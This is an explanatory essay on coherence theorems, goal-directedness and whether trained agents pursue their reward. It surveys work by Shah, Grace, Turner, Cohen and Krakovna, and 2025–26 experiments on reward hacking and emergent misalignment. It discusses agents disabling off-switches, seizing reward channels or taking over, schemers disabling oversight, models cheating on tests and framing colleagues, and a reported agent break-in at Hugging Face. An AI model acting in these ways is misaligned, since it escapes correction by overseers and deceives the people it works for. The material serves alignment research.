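In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Take any policy, let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A robot that just twitches maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, because it scores 1 at every step and no policy can do better.

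The construction needs a small change if the run can end early. Suppose the policy walks the robot off a ledge on the third step, ending the run with a total reward of 3. If the robot instead steps aside on that step and then follows the policy for ten more steps, it scores 12. A researcher who had used the construction in a paper suggested giving a reward of 0 on every step after the first departure from the policy. Stepping aside then scores only 2, so walking off the ledge is optimal again.

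The construction works because the utility function can depend on the entire history. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If outcomes are locations, this traveller could be described as money-pumped, having paid twice to end up at the starting point. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to histories as well as locations, and if outcomes are histories, the traveller simply wanted a trip.

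Coherence rules out more behaviour when the outcomes are specified. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* compares coherence to consistency in a cache, a store of results that a program has already computed. If a cache of Fibonacci numbers contains 3, 5 and 9 as consecutive entries, at least one must be wrong, because each number is the sum of the two before it. But Shah sees no reason to assume from the outset that an AI system has preferences over states of the world.

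Shah's robot twitches until it breaks, and all of its behaviour, including the breakdown, is optimal for its utility function. By contrast, a robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply. Harmless systems also maximise expected utility in the sense that Shah's robot does, so maximising it can't show that a system is dangerous. Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence avoids this problem by starting from systems that have goals.

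Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but he wants those who argue about AI risk to state this as a premise and defend it. He didn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe. One reviewer replied that Shah had misread his opponents, who meant only that an agent with goals should maximise expected utility.

### When the utility function is short

Shah makes an exception for agents that contain an explicit utility function and maximise it. He expects most of them to be goal-directed, because such a function must be relatively simple, and simple functions seem particularly likely to lead to goal-directed behaviour. The trivial function $U$ is usually complex, because its program has to include the whole policy.

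But some policies have very short descriptions. One of Shah's own examples of an agent without goals always chooses the option labelled A. The function that gives 1 for choosing A and 0 for anything else is about as short as a utility function can be. Whether an agent that maximises it is goal-directed depends on how the points add up over time.

Suppose that after each step there is a 5% chance that someone switches the agent off permanently, and that choosing option B once disables the switch immediately. If the agent counts only the next point, it always chooses A. If it maximises the discounted total with $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing A yields $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95) \approx 6.9$ points, while choosing B once and then A forever yields 9, so the agent disables the switch. A slightly longer reward function gives a point for A only if every earlier choice was also A. An agent that maximises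 this function never disables the switch, because it would earn no points after choosing B.

| Utility function | What a maximiser does |
|---|---|
| 0 whatever happens | Anything |
| 1 for choosing A, counting only the next step | Chooses A |
| 1 for each A, added up over time | Disables the switch, then chooses A |
| 1 for each A if all earlier choices were A, added up over time | Chooses A until someone switches it off |
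| 1 for each step that ends with the floor clean, added up over time | Cleans, and resists being switched off if the floor will get dirty again |

All five functions fit on one line, so a short utility function does not guarantee goal-directed behaviour. Nor does a prior that favours short programs, since it gives plenty of weight to functions like "always choose A". Shah's exception is more convincing for functions that people would bother to write, because people usually want a result, such as a clean floor, rather than a machine that only outputs A.

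### Predicting a system from its goal

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the twitching robot maximises a utility function but argues that treating it as a maximiser is a bad way to predict it. One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, calculate the consequences of every possible movement, and select the one whose consequences match what the robot will bring about. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. With a chess program, by contrast, asking which move would help it win is a far quicker way to predict it than working through its code by hand.

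Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. In an observer-dependent version, a system seems goal-directed to you if modelling it this way is your best way of predicting it. Fernandez expects this to be true of most systems more intelligent than us, and expects such systems to seek computing power and try to survive.

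Shah answered that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops have goals, but this is no reason to fear that laptops will take over. His reply works against the version that depends on the observer, but not against the one based on program length. Another commenter objected to both versions because finding out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser requires working out how it would behave, and by then one could check directly whether it would deceive people. A mouse is also goal-directed by this test but isn't dangerous, so the danger must depend on how capable the system is.

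### Why short descriptions do not reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a short description of an agent's behaviour does not by itself reveal what the agent wants. They study how an AI system could learn human preferences, but their reasoning applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi = p(R)$ and includes all of the agent's mistakes. Different pairs can produce the same policy. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

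Three such pairs can be built for any policy:

- a planner that follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, as in Shah's construction
- a planner that chooses the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

None of them says anything useful about what the agent wants, but they are always among the shortest pairs. Any program that describes the true planner and reward function also determines the policy, and a little fixed code turns the policy into one of these three pairs. If $(p', R')$ is one of them, then

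$$K(p', R') \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair $(p, R)$ that produces the policy. The constant $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. By similar reasoning, the true pair has an opposite of almost the same length, with the reward function negated and a planner that minimises wherever the true planner maximises. Watching the agent in more environments can't settle which pair is right.

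Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that a realistic description of a person is much longer than these three pairs. It would have to include, for example, how much the last digits of someone's social security number influence what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from the behaviour.

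Such assumptions can be modest. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues (2018) that favours short utility functions and assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but occasionally takes a random one. Fixing the planner in this way lets the method estimate the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent rather than "just a device".

The result also limits a related proposal in *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, which measures goal-directedness by how much shorter an agent's utility function is than a direct description of its behaviour. By Shah's construction, the utility function never has to be much longer than that description, and it may be far shorter. But suppose a goal takes 100 bits to describe, while the planner and its model of the world take 10,000. A program of about 10,100 bits can then produce the behaviour, so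 the goal saves a lot of space only if the planner doesn't count towards the length. We would have to examine the agent's internals to find out whether it actually contains a goal and a planner, because program length doesn't show this.

### A pressure towards coherence

Grace's reply to Shah focuses on the agent's internal preferences. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while in the other car one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, an observer can always invent a utility function that makes a twitching creature look coherent, but if the creature's actual preferences conflict, it has a reason to change them.

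She gives the example of an assistant that offers $5 a week for a gym membership. It then agrees to pay $7 a week for a membership that includes morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It ends up paying $6 a week for a membership with morning classes its user can't attend. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of deals, but if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently each time it compares them, it has a reason to become more consistent. Its makers have a similar reason to correct it, and more consistent rivals may outcompete it.

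Grace argues that correction probably makes an agent more goal-directed. If an agent will trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. A company that switches between three chief executives with different aims wastes much of its effort, and an agent that stops working against itself in this way has more effect on the world. Shah's argument is compatible with this, because a behaviour can become less likely while remaining logically possible.

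Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, though engineers can change software much faster than evolution changes people. A system that has nothing like preferences may not face this pressure at all. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

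In a later exchange, Shah and Grace largely agreed that coherence may turn an agent with weak or conflicting goals into one that pursues its goals consistently, but that another argument must explain why an intelligent system would have goals at all. Shah questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

### Whether there are any coherence theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems people cite don't support even the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only states which preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, and is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that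 preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. But the dollar may make no difference, because the egg and the album are too hard to compare. An agent with incomplete preferences like these can't be maximising expected utility. The egg alone and the egg with a dollar would both need the same utility as the album, but the egg with a dollar needs a higher utility than the egg alone.

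An agent with this gap could lose a dollar by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, then swapping the album for the egg alone. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap. It can avoid the loss by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump of this type without making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

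The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms. Thornley replies that the argument for completeness relies on assumptions about how agents choose that an agent with the rule would violate, and that the other three arguments assume completeness. This establishes that an advanced agent could have gaps in its preferences and still avoid needless losses, but not whether real AI systems will have them.

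Thornley's argument is compatible with Shah's claim that every behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah's function only reproduces what an agent does. If the agent keeps the album, the function assigns 1 to keeping it, however the agent compares the album with the egg. Thornley's argument is about those comparisons, which no utility function can represent.

### Training that grades later outcomes

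The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of coherence arguments, has since replied in a comment on Shah's essay that the objection ignores where agents come from. He argues that almost any reinforcement learning environment that bases reward on later outcomes will give little reward to strategies that go round in circles. Animals mostly behave as if they ranked what they want because evolution selected against waste in a similar way. A system could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades, but in his view training would remove that preference.

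The cleaning robot shows how this could work. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that wanders in a three-step circle before collecting dirt gets 27% less reward for that dirt than one that goes straight to it, so training favours the direct route. Yudkowsky also mentions the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks agents with circular preferences would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

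The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that this defends a premise that Shah had asked for. The case for danger needs one argument that the agent cares about outcomes, and another that a highly competent agent of that kind will seek power. Coherence arguments help only with the second. An agent that wanted to act at random could be very good at satisfying that desire without planning ahead, and it wouldn't seek power. Byrnes agrees that training on outcomes, especially with verifiable rewards, is a good reason to expect agents to care about outcomes. He strongly expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about them, but he doesn't think any theorem guarantees it.

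He illustrates the gap with a class of teenagers playing on a pretend stock market, who all want the prices to show funny numbers rather than to end up with the most fake money. The market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another commenter replied that these players would soon run out of money, and that whoever traded coherently would dominate the market. This reply is similar to Grace's point about competition, and it holds only if at least one player wants the money.

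Yudkowsky and Byrnes therefore disagree mostly about what to call the argument. A prediction about how developers will train their systems is an empirical claim, and it would support the same conclusion without any theorem about expected utility.

### What a reward for outcomes favours

The prediction applies to some simple rewards much better than others. When a model earns a point for choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question, nothing it does afterwards can change the reward. A table of questions and answers would earn full marks on the training set. When a coding agent works for several hours and then earns a point if the tests pass, the reward depends on the final state of the files. A fixed script would fail at the first unexpected error, while an agent that notices the error and tries something else can still earn the point.

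Even a reward for outcomes doesn't always favour goal-directed behaviour. Suppose a robot is rewarded for cleaning a floor of ten squares, each of which starts either clean or dirty. A robot that sweeps every square in a fixed order will clean the floor from any of the 1,024 starting states without looking for dirt. If using electricity reduces the reward, a robot that goes only to the dirty squares does better. If people move the furniture around, the fixed sweep may fail altogether. The more circumstances vary, and the more a wasted step reduces the reward, the more an agent gains by choosing actions for their effects and adapting.

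A simple reward that depends only on a few features of the result gives the same score to every way of reaching that result, so an agent loses no reward by changing its route when the usual one is blocked. A reward that scores each action can penalise a sensible detour, as can happen with the many driving rewards that include a term for staying near the centre of the lane. If an agent reliably earns a simple reward for outcomes in a varied environment, that is a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from it, whereas coherence theorems alone are not. It is weaker evidence about which goal the agent has, because many other goals may lead to the same rewarded result in training.

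## Whether training produces an agent that pursues its reward

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point whenever it drops a piece of rubbish into a bin, and after long training it does so reliably. An optimal policy for this reward might empty the bin onto the floor and fill it again, but the trained robot may not do this. Its learned goal, if it has one, is the outcome its network steers it towards, which could be a tidy room, a full bin or the points themselves.

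The theorems about optimal policies therefore apply to a trained robot only if training brings its policy close to an optimal one, or gives it a goal that leads to much the same behaviour.

### When an agent learns a different goal

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues published the best-known demonstrations that a learned goal can differ from the reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. One of them used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in training, so training could not select for one goal over the other.

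In another experiment, a simulated mouse earned its reward by reaching cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, and its distance from each seemed to affect the choice. The 2022 experiments also showed that the part of a network that estimates future reward and the part that chooses actions can generalise differently, so a single network may not have a single goal.

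The experiments used small networks that learned video games from scratch. They show that an agent can earn high reward without pursuing it, but not how often large models do this.

### Reward as an update to the network

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people should expect such results because of what reward does during training. In the simplest algorithms of the kind he has in mind, a reward $r$ changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

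$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the last factor is the direction that makes the action $a$ more probable in the situation $s$.

Suppose the robot has a single parameter and picks up rubbish with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ this is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, picking up an item and earning 1 point raises $\theta$ by 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The reward only scales the update, so doubling every reward and halving the learning rate would produce the same robot. The robot also doesn't receive the reward as an input, since its camera shows only rubbish and a bin.

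Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents by default. His example is someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, mostly thoughts about the friends, the shop and the slice. The reward makes the person more of a reward-seeker only to the extent that they were already thinking about reward.

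In the same way, training strengthens the robot's computations about rubbish. Suppose it later discovers that a person trains it by pressing a button. Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button in order to be rewarded. It might even avoid pressing it, because that would train it to press buttons, and then less rubbish would reach the bin. (It might still want to control the button to stop people from changing its goals, which would be power-seeking without reward-seeking.)

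Training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, but this does not by itself imply that those agents want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many genes as possible. He also argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the robot earns points only at the bin, and the bin is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for earning points. But if some training rooms contain red chairs, going to red objects will sometimes fail to earn points, and a robot that pursues the points themselves will do better.

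### Algorithms that would find the button

Some training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. Tabular Q-learning, for example, keeps a separate estimate of the return for every action in every state. If it tries each action in each state infinitely often and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate, its estimates converge to the correct values. Suppose putting an item in the bin earns 1 point and pressing the button earns 10. After enough presses, the estimate for the button will be the highest, and the robot will prefer it whatever it did before.

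But the robot has to try the button first. If it chooses at random among three actions on 1% of its steps, the probability that it presses the button at least once in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{300}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.96.$$

If the agent never tries the button, its estimate for pressing it never changes. Turner compares the button to an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. A person who learned by one of these algorithms would eventually travel there to take it, but real people can avoid ever trying it. An agent in the real world that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The convergence proofs also mostly fail for neural networks, which have no separate table entry for each situation.

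An agent that plans, using a model of what earns reward to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, can choose the button before it has ever pressed it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target of many reinforcement learning algorithms. In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods. These methods, commonly used for language models, adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with.

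Critics also cite reward hacking by language models as evidence that these models pursue reward. But a model that writes the expected answers into its code might be aiming to pass the tests, to look successful or to earn reward. Turner distinguishes such unintended solutions from attempts to change the reward signal itself. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step into editing its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials, and Turner counts this result in favour of his view.

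Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he assumed that an agent would learn to care about its tasks before it knew what reward was, as children do. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. By his criteria, a counterexample would be a model that developers haven't trained or told to maximise reward, but that chooses reward over the task in more than 70% of clear choices and tries to influence the reward signal.

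### An agent that asks where its reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to take control of its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads.

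The agent can find out by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the card, so the agent will conclude that it should maximise the number the camera sees. This argument requires several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about what produces its reward.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information.
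- It doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more likely.
- It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
- It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control over what the camera sees.

Even a slight suspicion might be enough to make the test worthwhile if many steps remain. Suppose the box displays 0.6, the card says 1, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $q$. If that hypothesis is true, keeping the card in place earns an extra 0.4 points per step. With $T$ steps left, the test is worth about $0.4\,qT$ points. For $q = 0.001$ and a million steps, this is 400 points. For $q$ of one in a billion and only five steps, it is two billionths of a point, which even a trivial loss of points from testing would outweigh. For this reason, one remedy Cohen and colleagues discuss is myopia, which means training agents to care only about the near future.

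Cohen thinks the argument fails for a chess program. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that runs a chess game and records the winner, and the program has no good way to test between them by moving pieces. But the reward function's simplicity isn't enough to rule out the second hypothesis. An agent in the physical world already needs to know about cameras and computers, so including them in a hypothesis adds little complexity.

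People also can't easily tell the agent that rewards from the card don't count. If they press a button to mark such rewards as invalid, the agent can hypothesize that its reward is the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people.

In Cohen's view, the best way to maximise the camera's number over the long run would be to take over the world, so that nobody could interfere. The agent would keep using resources for protection even if its chance of losing control were already one in a million, because reducing that chance to one in ten million would still raise its expected reward.

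A critic compared the agent to a monk who refuses a drug he knows would feel better than any meditation, because it would change what he cares about. Cohen replied that the agent's deeper motive doesn't matter if it keeps revising its idea of success to fit its rewards and then pursues that. So the disagreement is about whether an agent still learns what to aim for after training. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and has to work out from its rewards what each game requires. A language model with fixed parameters usually receives no reward while it works, although a coding agent that can run the tests gets similar information.

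### Goals that training leaves open

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) assume that a trained agent learns some goal, which may differ from its training reward. They represent this goal by a reward function. A goal is training-compatible if everything the agent does in training is optimal for that goal. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible. They then assume that the learned goal is drawn uniformly at random from the training-compatible goals.

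Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or go on, and where every state it can reach is one it never visited in training. Swapping the values of these states doesn't affect which actions were optimal in training, so the new goal is still compatible. This makes it possible to apply the retargetability theorem to the set of compatible goals. If there are $n$ states that the agent could revisit often enough, then

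$$P(\text{the agent avoids shutdown}) \;\ge\; \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The proof also requires that no state has a negative value and that the discount factor is high. In the model, the agent receives the value of the shutdown state only once, but it can receive the value of another state repeatedly.

Suppose training has taught the robot to go to a bin instead of a doorway, so the bin is worth more than the doorway under every compatible goal. In a new building, the robot is one step away from an off switch and from three rooms where it could stay forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in a room worth $r$ per step is worth $r/(1 - 0.9) = 10r$. The table shows the results for two sets of values. Each set can be assigned to the four new places in 24 ways.

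| Values of the new places | If switching off has the highest value | If a room has the highest value | Goals that avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 3, 2, 1 | Switches off, since 100 is more than 30 | Stays on | 18 of 24 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Stays on, since 30 is more than 4 | Stays on | 24 of 24 |

All 48 goals lead to the same behaviour in training. In the first row, the share of goals that lead the robot to avoid shutdown is exactly the 3/4 that the theorem guarantees. In the second row, the robot stays on even when being off has the highest value, because it gets that value only once. If it got the value at every step, the count would be 18 of 24 again. Part of the tendency to avoid shutdown therefore comes from counting the value of being off only once.

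The more important assumption is that training places no limits on the values of new states. This is false for goals that depend on a few features. If the robot learned to value bins, it also values a new room with a bin. Swapping that room's value with the value of being off would produce a goal that no longer values rooms for their bins. The robot's behaviour depends on which features it learned to value, and counting new states doesn't show which features those are.

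In the comments on the result, Turner objected that drawing at random from the compatible goals poorly predicts what networks learn. For the mouse, one compatible goal rewards only the bottom-left square of any maze that wasn't in the training set. If the mouse's goal in a new maze of 25 by 25 squares were a random square, that square would be in the top-right block 4% of the time. But the mouse tended to go to that block and look for cheese, as Turner had predicted before seeing how it behaved in new mazes.

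Krakovna agreed that the assumption is strong and said she had not meant the result to cover language models. She defended the narrower claim that one can predict shutdown avoidance without knowing which compatible goal the agent has. Another commenter added that the agent doesn't need to represent a reward function internally, as long as its behaviour is optimal for one. Turner replied that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact, which is the same problem Shah raised for coherence arguments with his example of a twitching robot. Turner still expects goal-directed agents to seek power for instrumental reasons, but doesn't think this result gives a valid argument for it.

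### Turner's disavowal of his featurized results

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had earlier made a related objection to Turner's own theorems. Instrumental convergence is about how trained agents pursue the goals they have learned, and these goals may be distributed differently from reward functions. Ngo suggested that neural networks might easily learn to follow rules of conduct and very rarely learn to plan for outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function would then do well without developing a drive for power. He also pointed out that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal.

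Turner replied at the time that optimal policies are a useful simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had made his own work much less useful. On 16 May 2023 he added a note to his 2022 post on featurized rewards, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that reward functions are not goals, that real policies are not optimal, and that reward usually serves to update the network. He thought the later work on retargetability treated reward functions more realistically.

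Turner's disavowal doesn't affect the mathematics. A theorem about optimal policies can still describe an agent that has an internal goal and plans competently to achieve it, as Turner allows. But the theorem has to be applied to the goal the agent has learned, and the training reward is only indirect evidence of that goal.

### Rewards that no model can pursue

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model specialised in mathematics, with a reward that depended only on chance. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

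Pursuing the reward can't explain these gains. When the reward is random, a model can't raise its expected reward by changing its policy. A model that pursued the reward for wrong answers would have become worse at mathematics. Shao and colleagues found that the model already tended to work through problems in computer code, which was useful, and that the share of responses using code rose from 65% to over 90%. They traced the effect of random rewards to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update, which incidentally strengthened what the model already did often.

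The same rewards often failed with other model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Other researchers later found signs that the test problems were in the Qwen model's earlier training data. Only accurate rewards consistently improved its performance on newly generated arithmetic problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward can change a model's behaviour without becoming its goal, but it provides little evidence about what a model learns when the reward is informative and training lasts much longer.

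### Comparing candidate goals

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, compares possible motives by asking how well each one gets itself selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later restatement, describes a causal chain from an AI's actions in training to its reward, and from there to its influence once developers deploy it. A "cognitive pattern" that causes actions with high reward is more likely to survive training. The restatement compares three kinds of pattern:

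- Fitness-seekers want reward, or the influence in deployment that it leads to, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence in deployment as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges want a collection of things that led to reward in training, such as passing tests and pleasing the user.

If all three patterns perform perfectly in training, they behave identically there, including cheating when that earns more reward. Their behavior differs after training. A capable fitness-seeker may look for new ways to control its score, and a schemer may disable oversight, while a kludge is unlikely to be good at strategies unlike anything in its training.

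Suppose, as a toy model, that each training update multiplies the weight of a pattern by $1 + 0.01r$, where $r$ is its average reward. "Do what the user asked" earns 0.98, because a few faulty tests reject honest work, while "pass the tests" earns 1.00. Even if the first pattern starts with 1,000 times the weight of the second, the second overtakes it after about 35,000 updates. If the tests are accurate and both patterns earn 1.00, the ratio between their weights never changes, so whichever starts with more weight stays ahead. The number of updates means little for a real network, which doesn't contain a list of separate patterns and where one update can strengthen several of them, but selection still can't distinguish between goals that always earn the same reward.

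A simple reward function usually rewards something the agent can observe, such as a full bin or a passed test. If that thing always comes with the reward, an agent that pursues it earns as much as one that pursues the reward itself, and doesn't need a concept of reward. A simple reward therefore makes "pass the tests" an easy goal to learn, but gives "earn reward" no advantage over it. A reward model's score, by contrast, depends on many qualities at once, so an agent that pursues only one of them, such as length, earns less than one that can predict the score and aim for it.

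Training on many tasks may favour reward-seeking over a kludge of proxies, even if each task has a simple reward. A language model may have to match answers in one task, pass tests in another and satisfy a rubric in a third. A kludge needs a different proxy for each, whereas "do whatever earns reward" covers them all. Turner acknowledged in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a broad range of tasks might favour reward-based thinking for this reason. However, "do what the user wants" is equally general and earns just as much reward wherever the checks are accurate. Reward-seeking can earn more where the checks are wrong, so short reward rules encourage it mainly when they cause such errors.

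Ngo doubts that reward is a natural goal for a network to learn, because it is abstract, isn't part of the agent's input and has no clear meaning outside training. An agent that wanted reward might spend its time in deployment trying to get its work included in the training data. A critic replied that training discourages this, since an agent that sacrifices reward to get its work included scores worse whenever its work is included. The critic also argued that graders make many mistakes, so an agent that cares only about the task will earn less than one that cares about the grader's opinion, and considered reward-seeking about as likely as not. Ngo thinks it more likely that an agent will first acquire other goals and then seek reward as a means to them, as a schemer would.

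The behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI's goals may change when it reflects on its own motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says this reflection might matter more than anything else. The model also leaves out how ideas may spread between AI systems once they have better memory and communication. The goals that training selects could therefore keep changing long after training ends.

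## How language models trained on simple rewards behave

A simple reward does not determine which goals a model learns, so researchers train models and observe their behavior. Most of the experiments date from 2026 and use language models that earned reward for passing tests or matching answers. The agents in the theorems have a fixed objective and choose whatever actions best achieve it. Whether a language model resembles them depends a good deal on whether it thinks it is being graded.

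### Siding with the grader

A model that writes what its grader rewards may be following the grader, or it may think that the user wants the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate these explanations by planting beliefs in a model. They train one copy on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. They then compare how often the two copies use list comprehensions:

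$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, leadership for}).$$

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. If the documents had only made list comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero.

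The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, applied this method to several checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones on three features of coding style, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish its task. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early checkpoint's behaviour changed little.

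This is the most direct evidence that training can teach a language model to pursue its reward, but it comes from a single run. A model also gives up nothing by choosing a loop over a list comprehension, so the coding tests don't measure how much it would give up for reward. The size of a gap is hard to interpret by itself. An unmodified open model, gpt-oss-120b, already had an average gap of 33 points on list comprehensions, and the gap rose to 86 in a version that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

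### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to exploit one flawed reward may learn more generally to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and look for whichever is easier to satisfy. The best-known evidence that reward exploitation generalizes comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models learned to cheat in Anthropic's own training environments and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Because outsiders had no access to those models or environments, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiments with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

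Researchers trained four models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. The reward had two terms, passing the tests and putting the reasoning in the right format, weighted 4 to 1. In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In the other, they left the loopholes out of the prompt, and the model learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 invented documents. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

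All four models learned to cheat under most settings when given the prompt, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents alone. The table shows how some of the models that learned to cheat behaved afterwards. The first column of results gives the average of six tests of misbehaviour. The second gives the result of the test that contributed most to that average for the Olmo models, in which a model could frame a colleague.

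| Model and version | Average of six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% |

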